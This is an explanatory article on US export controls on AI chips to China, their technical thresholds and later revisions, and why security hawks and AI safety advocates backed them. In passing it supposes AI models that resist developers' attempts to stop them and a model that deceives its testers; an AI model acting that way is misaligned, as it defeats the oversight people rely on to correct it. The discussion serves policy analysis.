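# AI chip export controls and the alliance of security hawks and AI safety advocates

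## What do the controls on AI chips restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse one. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), used to train and run large AI models in data centers. The controls also cover the machines that make such chips, and since 2023 they have applied to dozens of countries besides China, because buyers there can pass chips on to China. The Biden administration wrote the rules in 2022 and tightened them in 2023. The Trump administration loosened them for some chips in January 2026, then in November 2026 extended the rules to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

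Much of the support for the controls has come from two groups. Security hawks are officials, legislators and analysts who back the controls mainly to keep China from gaining military and technological power. AI safety advocates are people and organisations who judge them mainly by their effect on severe risks from advanced AI, such as misuse or loss of human control over it. Many people belong to both groups, though chip policy also involves many people outside them.

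### Why chips are the part that governments can control

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a GPU does thousands. Even so, a single GPU would need centuries to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips, which exchange partial results throughout training. People in the field call the total processing power available to a developer "compute".

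American rules have at different times limited three properties of AI chips. Processing speed is how fast a chip does arithmetic. Interconnect speed is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast it reads from its own memory. This matters most when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for roughly every word of the answer.

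Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and its American rival AMD designs many of the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips for both. TSMC depends in turn on a handful of toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whose machines coat and etch the silicon. Chips are easier to control than model weights or research papers, which can be sent abroad as files. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and running a useful number of them requires a building, a power supply and cooling. Smugglers do move chips across borders, but a government that wants to slow another country's AI development has no better target.

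US export law applies to an Nvidia GPU shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai even if the chip never enters the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the law covers a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a plant that relies on them, as all advanced chip plants do.

### How an export licence works

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law. The Act empowers the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a list of controlled goods and to forbid their export without a licence. It covers direct shipments, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and hear comments before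 acting. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen chip controls overnight, and Congress can bind it only by passing a law.

An exporter first looks up the item's control number on the Commerce Control List, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State. The review policy varies by kind of item. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless there is a special reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the item and any safeguards without presuming an answer.

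The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because it reasoned that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. Counts of denied licences therefore understate how much trade a presumption of denial stops.

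The controls cover customers as well as goods. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and other bodies, and exporters need a licence to send them even goods that would otherwise ship without one. In 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, so that more foreign-made goods needed a licence. Four of the 28 had been listed since 2015 for work on supercomputers that American officials believed China was using in nuclear weapons research.

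### The 2022 rule and the chips that slipped under it

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two export control numbers in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. 3A090 covers GPUs and other processors of similar power, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain those chips. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons.

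A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its leading data center chip until that year, narrowly met both conditions, with an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,992. Its successor, the H100, exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin.

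The same rule also restricted China's ability to make such chips. It required licences to export certain chipmaking machines to China, and it required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips there, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, also make chipmaking machines, and the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions during 2023.

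The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could legally avoid it by selling chips that met only one. It cut the A100's interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing speed the same, and sold this version in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, whose interconnect ran at 900 gigabytes per second, and called that version the H800. A Chinese developer who linked thousands of H800s lost some time waiting for data to move between chips, but the chips' raw processing speed was unchanged.

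### What changed in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that it dropped the interconnect test, which Nvidia had designed its China models around. The second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a simpler version of the old processing score. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors.

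Control number 3A090 now has two tiers:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers weaker chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Data center chips in 3A090.a need a license, with denial presumed for China. Data center chips in 3A090.b go through a notification procedure: the seller tells BIS about the planned shipment, and the chips can be shipped if officials raise no objection within 25 days. BIS said a sufficiently well-funded developer could still train large AI systems with these lower-tier chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and go through the same notification procedure above it.

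The density measure keeps manufacturers from avoiding the main limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main limit, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each piece would have the same density as the original, about 19, so all four would still fall in 3A090.a. A manufacturer can get a low density only by spreading little processing power over a lot of expensive silicon, which makes the workaround a poor bargain.

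The 2022 licence requirement for chips had applied to China. In 2023 BIS extended it to a long list of other countries because it was worried about diversion, the practice of moving a legally exported chip on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. Officials would presume approval for most of the added countries. They would still presume denial for Macau, for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and for companies headquartered in any of those places, wherever the chips were going.

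Industry had complained that the 2022 rule came without warning. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers.

### Working out a chip's score

The formula in the 2023 rule is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could in theory perform. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies, commonly 8 or 16 binary digits. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from picking whichever format gives the lowest figure. Where the results still differ, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores. Bureau of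 Industry and Security officials gave the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Its silicon area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. Either result is enough to put it in 3A090.a.

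The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, a little over 1% below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the density test also applies. The H20's silicon is the size of the H100's, which gives it a density of about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. The chip passes every test in the rule, and Nvidia almost certainly designed it to do so.

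The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which left the H20 weak for training but rather good for running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would now need a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed.

Memory bandwidth has been part of the written rules since January 2026, when BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One condition caps a seller's shipments to China at half of what it ships to American customers of the same chip. The cap is therefore zero for a model like the H800, which Nvidia made only for China.

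The table lists the chips that matter most in the arguments over the controls. The scores apply the formula above to Nvidia's published speeds. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. Blackwell is the next generation, and its figures are for the B200 model.

| Chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Licence required since 2022, with denial presumed; within the limits for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
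| H800 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023; denial presumed since then |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025; BIS began granting licences in August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Denial presumed until January 2026; case-by-case review since then |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Denial presumed throughout |

Legal permission to export a chip does not guarantee a sale. The Straits Times, in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026), carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November 17. Nvidia gave no reason. It had also asked for permission to sell advanced Blackwell chips there, which the Trump administration never gave.

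### Renting instead of buying

These thresholds concern where a chip goes and who receives it. For several years they left open whether the controls covered remote access, which means using chips in a foreign data center over the internet without owning or importing them. A Chinese company could rent time on H100s in Malaysia, for example, without the hardware entering China. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

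BIS reversed itself with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centers count together. The requirement also applies to chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them out on that scale. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, within about 1% of the formula's result. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run models for customers or do modest research, but frontier developers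 train on clusters many times that size, so any foreign cluster large enough for it to compete with them would require an American licence.

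## Why did security hawks and AI safety advocates want the same controls?

The official reasons for the 2022 rule, which include China's military modernisation and mass surveillance, are the concerns of security hawks, and a person could share all of them without fearing runaway AI. Many AI safety advocates also backed chip controls, but their reasons had at least as much to do with chips as with China. They wanted governments to be able to control who can build the most powerful AI models, and chips looked like the best way to do it.

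### The security argument

Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States' "sliding scale" approach to export controls, under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, no longer worked (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them.

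Keeping a steady lead and seeking the largest possible lead call for different rules. Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit whenever a new generation of chips appears, so the rival can always buy slightly older chips. If they want the largest possible lead, they keep the limit fixed, as the 2022 rule did, and the gap grows with every generation.

Sullivan also drew on the example of Russia, which the United States and its allies had cut off from advanced technology earlier that year after it invaded Ukraine. He said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary's army over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands.

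Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and later became head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, defends the change on historical grounds. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, he points out that the United States never aimed for a two-generation lead over the Soviet Union. During the Cold War it worked with its allies through a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The idea of staying two generations ahead caught on after the Soviet collapse, when America had no comparable enemy. Chhabra believes that China is planning for a war with the United States and that the looser standard therefore no longer makes sense.

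David Feith, who was senior director for technology and national security on President Trump's National Security Council, recently told the Senate why he thinks AI chips matter so much to armies. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, describes Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war, and Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. He also fears what governments can do to their own citizens once AI can combine voice recordings, location data, purchases and medical records, and he expects China to export such systems. Feith does not show how much either operation owed to frontier models or to large stocks of chips. His examples are better evidence that AI will matter in war than that chip exports will decide who wins.

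The controls cover all of China, even though most buyers there are ordinary businesses, because those businesses may also supply the state's security agencies. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services when Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Chinese cloud companies already sell computing and cybersecurity services to the security agencies, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't sell them AI too. If he is right, American officials can't separate harmless buyers from harmful ones and have to restrict them all.

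Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Chhabra, guessed that perhaps 1 or 2% of the chips would go directly to work such as nuclear modelling. Chhabra replied that some collateral damage was unavoidable, and that a government should accept more of it if it expects AI to be transformative. He said that in 2022 weapons modelling was the easiest reason for people to understand, but that it uses too few chips for export controls to affect it much. A big focus at the time, he said, was where language models were heading. So the hawks' case already included a forecast about AI that safety advocates would have found familiar.

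The forecast justifies controls only if China can't get what it needs elsewhere. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argues that compute is the one major input China is meaningfully short of. He notes that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and that it trains far more scientists and engineers. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the Chinese company Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

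Even Chhabra expects the shortage to end. He thinks China has been determined to replace American chips since the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and that no policy is likely to stop it. He summarises Chinese industrial strategy as buying a product until Chinese companies can make it, then driving out the foreign supplier. The controls would therefore work for only a limited period, which he considers decisive because he expects transformative AI within about three years. His argument is much weaker for someone who expects it in twenty years, since China might have its own advanced chips by then and American companies would have given up the sales for little benefit.

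### The safety argument

Safety advocates worry about what a very capable model might do, whoever trains it. Such a model might help a terrorist group design a pathogen, or pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. To prevent this, a government would need to know who is training these models and be able to intervene.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), including researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why chips are the best place to start. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rated each on how easily a government could detect, withhold and measure it, and on how few suppliers control it. Compute scored high on all four criteria, while the other inputs and the finished model did not.

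Security hawks and AI safety advocates both wanted controls on chips mostly because chips are physical objects. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting the power for networking and cooling, so it is difficult to hide. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and only one developer can use a chip at a time. Governments can't control algorithms in the same way. In the 1970s, the American government tried to restrict an encryption method called RSA and failed.

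Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should watch training, rather than only punish harmful uses, because a finished model is too easy to run. A single copy needs relatively few chips, and a thief who steals the weights can run it somewhere the law doesn't reach. A model can also do damage far from where it is running, for example if a user shares a pathogen that it designed. Training needs a large cluster, which is easier for regulators to detect.

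The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this plan. A government could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data center doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some small, specialised models may be dangerous without much compute. The paper discusses using compute to monitor developers, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce safety rules, though its authors disagree about which of these policies would be wise. It doesn't make a case for denying chips to China. Export controls rely on the same properties of chips, but they mainly determine who gets the chips.

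So why did people who reason like this support export controls? They offered several answers, and some are better than others.

One reason is that a small number of developers is easier to oversee. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and a lead author on the compute paper, makes this point in the most detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield calculates that the compute used for frontier training grew 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Another increase of that size would require a data center that uses as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. If only five to ten companies can afford this, governments can concentrate on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point when he told ChinaTalk that the Chinese company DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to make models at or near the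 frontier, and that its place there depended on how many chips it could get.

Belfield's argument is mostly about cost, though, and cost would keep the number of developers low even without export controls. The controls mean that fewer of those developers are Chinese. This makes oversight easier only if the remaining developers are effectively supervised, and a Chinese developer that carries on with smuggled or domestic chips is probably harder to supervise than one that buys openly. Belfield also says his proposals would lose much of their appeal if extra compute stopped improving models, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

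A more influential answer is that a lead over China gives American companies time to make their models safe. Schneider asked Amodei how someone who had warned about racing could support controls aimed at winning the race. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Suppose an American company finds that its new model deceives the people testing it, and that fixing the problem will take six months. If the nearest Chinese developer is a year behind, the company can fix the model and still be ahead, but if that developer is two months behind, the company will be under heavy pressure to release the model as it is.

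A developer that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and chip controls don't widen that second lead. Unless American law or an agreement between companies makes them all slow down, none of them has much reason to use the lead over China to work more carefully.

It's also unclear whether the people who want the lead intend to use it to slow down. After DeepSeek came close to American models at a lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the news made controls "even more existentially important". His reasoning, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, was that AI systems may eventually help to build better ones, so a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage for the United States and its allies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that authoritarian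 governments could use AI for repression and to alter the balance of power. These are the hawks' arguments, made by a company that presents itself as focused on safety. They are also in tension with the idea of buying time, because a six-month pause uses up six months of the lead, and a developer that wants a lasting advantage has to keep going.

Amodei also groups chip controls with transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs, as measures that many safety advocates supported because they keep options open. He says these measures are not enough. On this view, the controls are worth having because a government that can restrict chips today may be able to do something more useful with that power later.

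### Turning chip controls into a safety agreement

Two proposals for what that something might be borrow from the international system for nuclear material. Under that system, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept the agency's safeguards.

Belfield sees the October 2022 controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime for chips. He would turn them into a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that make advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Members would sell large quantities of chips only to countries that regulate their frontier developers and pass international inspection. A country that lost access could regain it by meeting those requirements.

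The threat is effective because chips age quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for a decade, so it needs a continuing supply. Belfield would start with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, then add audits and hardware security features, and only then make access conditional on safety rules.

He expects countries without the right to buy to resent those with it, as many non-nuclear states resent the nuclear treaty, and thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might refuse to cooperate. He also thinks the inspection agency would probably begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over the existing controls and Western fear of espionage. But he points out that his agreement would offer China a way back, which the 2024 controls did not.

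Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who also worked on the compute paper, puts more weight on the incentive to join. The name of his proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace", which offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international rules. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the economic benefits of AI with poorer countries, and cooperate to keep dangerous models and the chips for building them away from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose its access to chips.

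O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but he warns that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the scheme will be seriously weaker without China as a member. The offer of chips can influence China only while China needs them, so a government that wants to trade access for safety rules has to do so before the controls lose their force. Hawks have no such deadline, because they would keep denying chips until denial stopped working.

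### Where the two arguments part

The two groups could support the same rule in 2022 because it didn't require them to agree on the purpose of the lead. The table lists the questions on which their reasoning leads to different policies.

| Question | Security argument | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lead for? | Military, economic and political advantage over China, for as long as possible | Time to test models and agree on rules, which has value only if developers use it |
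| Should governments also limit allies and American companies? | Mostly no: Feith wants light regulation at home and confident exports to trusted partners | Yes: Belfield and O'Keefe would make every member country regulate its own frontier developers |
| May the United States trade chips for concessions? | Not for commercial favours: Chhabra warns against exchanging advanced technology for minerals | Yes, if the concession is safety regulation that outsiders can verify |
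| What would justify lifting the controls? | An end to the military rivalry, or Chinese chips good enough to make the controls pointless | Proof that the buyer's country enforces common safety rules, or evidence that compute no longer determines what a model can do |

Each column simplifies a range of opinion. Hawks, for instance, disagree about allies. The Biden administration's last major chip rule divided the world into three groups and left only a small set of close allies almost unrestricted, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, objects that controls should constrain adversaries and leave allies alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, takes a position in between. It recommends building data centers with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to prevent either country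 from overtaking America's lead in compute. This treats even partners as possible rivals, but the concern is still who has the most chips, not whether anyone is using them safely.

Safety advocates vary even more. Those at the far end want to be able to stop frontier training everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button", with limits on chip production, hardware that blocks very large training runs, and export controls as one of eleven tools. For advocates with this goal, a rule that slows Chinese developers but not American ones is at best a small part of what is needed.

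The two groups differ most clearly when they respond to the same fact. Feith describes Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and he expects similar shocks in biology. He sees this as a reason to keep chips from China while defending light regulation at home in the same testimony, whereas a safety advocate would see it as a reason to regulate the American company that built the model.

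Or suppose that China offered to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centers and to let them test its models before release, in return for advanced chips. Belfield's proposal is designed for such an offer. A hawk who accepts Chhabra's reasoning would refuse, because well-tested models can still help an army plan an attack. That hawk could still support talks to keep the competition from turning into a war, without agreeing to give China more chips. In an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described his own approach as competing "like hell" while managing the rivalry through intensive talks.

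Security hawks and AI safety advocates would also disagree about selling 100,000 advanced chips to a friendly democracy that had no AI safety rules. Most hawks would be happy to make the sale, while Belfield's agreement would block it.

### Do the controls suit both optimists and pessimists about AI?

Two very different arguments lead to the same rule, which might suggest that chip controls make sense whatever one thinks about AI. To test this, the matrix below separates views of AI from views of China. "Severe risk" here means a risk of catastrophe from misuse or loss of control, and a "grave" rivalry is one in which Chinese military or political dominance is a serious possibility.

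| | Chinese rivalry is grave | Chinese rivalry is modest |
|---|---|---|
| Severe AI risk is likely | Worthwhile, if American developers use the lead to be careful | Worthwhile only as a step towards rules that also bind American developers |
| Severe AI risk is unlikely | Worthwhile, if AI will shape military power and China can't soon replace the chips | Hardly worthwhile, beyond narrow limits on military buyers |

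The case for the controls is simplest for someone who thinks the rivalry with China is grave and severe AI risk is unlikely, which is roughly the position of a hawk who wants light regulation at home. This person doesn't need AI development to slow overall, but does need the controls to hold China back, because the policy offers no other benefit. If the controls have slowed Chinese developers only a little, or have helped Huawei more than they hurt it, this person should oppose them.

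People who fear both AI and China have two reasons to support the controls, so the alliance feels natural to them. But the controls make AI safer only if American developers use some of their lead to take more care, and if the controls do not push both countries to move faster. If either condition fails, these people have to weigh the security benefit against an AI risk that is as high as before or higher.

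Controls aimed only at China are an odd choice for someone who thinks severe AI risk is likely but the rivalry with China is modest. American companies build the most capable models, so most of the danger is in the United States, where the export rules don't apply. The controls may also antagonise a government whose cooperation any worldwide agreement would need. Such a person should support them only if they think governments are likely to turn them into common safety rules later, as Belfield and O'Keefe hope.

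Some critics of Anthropic dispute the view of China that its case depends on. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as religious doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Readers who agree belong in the right-hand column, where the case for the controls is much weaker regardless of the risk from AI.

Someone who thinks both dangers are small has little reason to restrict a profitable trade. The Entity List already lets officials block sales to particular military buyers, which will seem sufficient to someone who believes that commercial chips mostly stay in commercial hands.

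So the policy suits both optimists and pessimists about AI, provided that they agree about China. But some optimists think severe AI risk is unlikely because AI will be powerful but manageable, and others because it will never be very powerful. The matrix doesn't separate these two groups, and the hawks' argument works only for the first. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, useful in offices and factories but no great advantage in war, then a large lead in chips isn't worth much, and the United States will have given up sales and annoyed its allies to protect it.

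## How did the two groups come to work together?

Several of the officials who designed the 2022 controls came from a think tank launched by Open Philanthropy, a donor that counts advanced AI among the possible causes of a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists worry about an AI catastrophe more than almost anything else.

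### A think tank with two purposes

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy explained why it trusted the founding director, Jason Matheny, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had worked in global health for years. Open Philanthropy found him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and well respected by defence and intelligence officials. According to Transformer's critical 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he had also researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

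His founding team had a similar mix. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch. Ben Buchanan studied cybersecurity and statecraft at Georgetown. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET hoping to make security officials more careful about racing China, not to help the United States outrun it. It wrote that people in national security often care too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make the worst risks from AI much worse. It took the point from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, wrote for CNAS. Less than four years later, former CSET researchers were helping to write rules that Jake Sullivan justified by the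 need for as large a lead as possible, which raises the question of whether the safety advocates persuaded the security officials or the officials persuaded them.

CSET's early work on chips concentrated on the machines that make them. In April 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, published a paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, which CSET described as a strategic interest of the United States and friendly democracies. This goal differs from denying China the chips, because sellers keep some leverage over China if it can't make advanced chips but can still buy them. The 2022 rule restricted both the machines and the chips, and people who later defended chip sales to China used the dependence argument against the rule.

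Matheny (2020), in *Testimony before the House Budget Committee*, cited the Khan and Flynn paper when he asked Congress for multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment. He said the United States and its allies were in a strong position because they made more than 90% of it. The request came at the end of a speech mostly about the benefits of AI, visas for foreign scientists, and federal money for research, including research on safety and testing. Matheny didn't mention catastrophe. He argued that democracies should stay at the leading edge, and any security hawk could have given the same speech. That makes it hard to tell from public statements whether security or AI safety moved him more, or whether he saw them as separate concerns.

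Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. Its 2021 report recommended export controls on China. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that it had found a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the first Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use that chokepoint. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the publication that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions in developing the policy.

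### From Georgetown to the White House

By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Khan, McGuire and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET author, had all joined the Biden administration, working at the National Security Council and the White House science office. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that as early as the presidential transition they had instructions to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Their plan later grew to cover AI chips. Chhabra became one of its main architects, and his job was largely to get the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree to it. A former Commerce official said the team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" under existing law.

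Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. In August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said the crisis did not cause the controls but made them more urgent. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

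Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had left by then. He now runs RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government. While in office he hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on records of that arrangement, reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his time in government. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

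### Did the safety side drive the policy?

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls longtermists "key players" in the October 2022 decision on the controls. Longtermists believe that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do now, which for many of them means preventing an AI catastrophe. A later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, argues that the controls looked as if CSET had carefully directed them. According to Transformer, WIRED also traced the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

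The first Trump administration had already done much of what a containment policy needs, without help from effective altruists. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. When Huawei's suppliers avoided the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, it extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from selling to the company. It also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to hold back ASML's best machines. In October 2020, before Biden took office, Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) reported that a congressional committee was working on further chip restrictions and that the Commerce Department was conducting a review with the same purpose.

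Biden and Sullivan also had their own reasons. According to The Wire China, the president wanted the chip controls to be narrow, but he told his staff to "go for the jugular" on competition with China in general. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States wouldn't use against Russia the measure it was planning for China. The United States did so two months later. Sullivan evidently saw the rule as a weapon against adversaries generally, and AI risk had nothing to do with the Russian case.

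The argument over the 2023 update also looks like an ordinary security dispute. The Commerce Department suggested letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the other three departments and the White House refused. Republicans in Congress complained that even the final rules were too soft.

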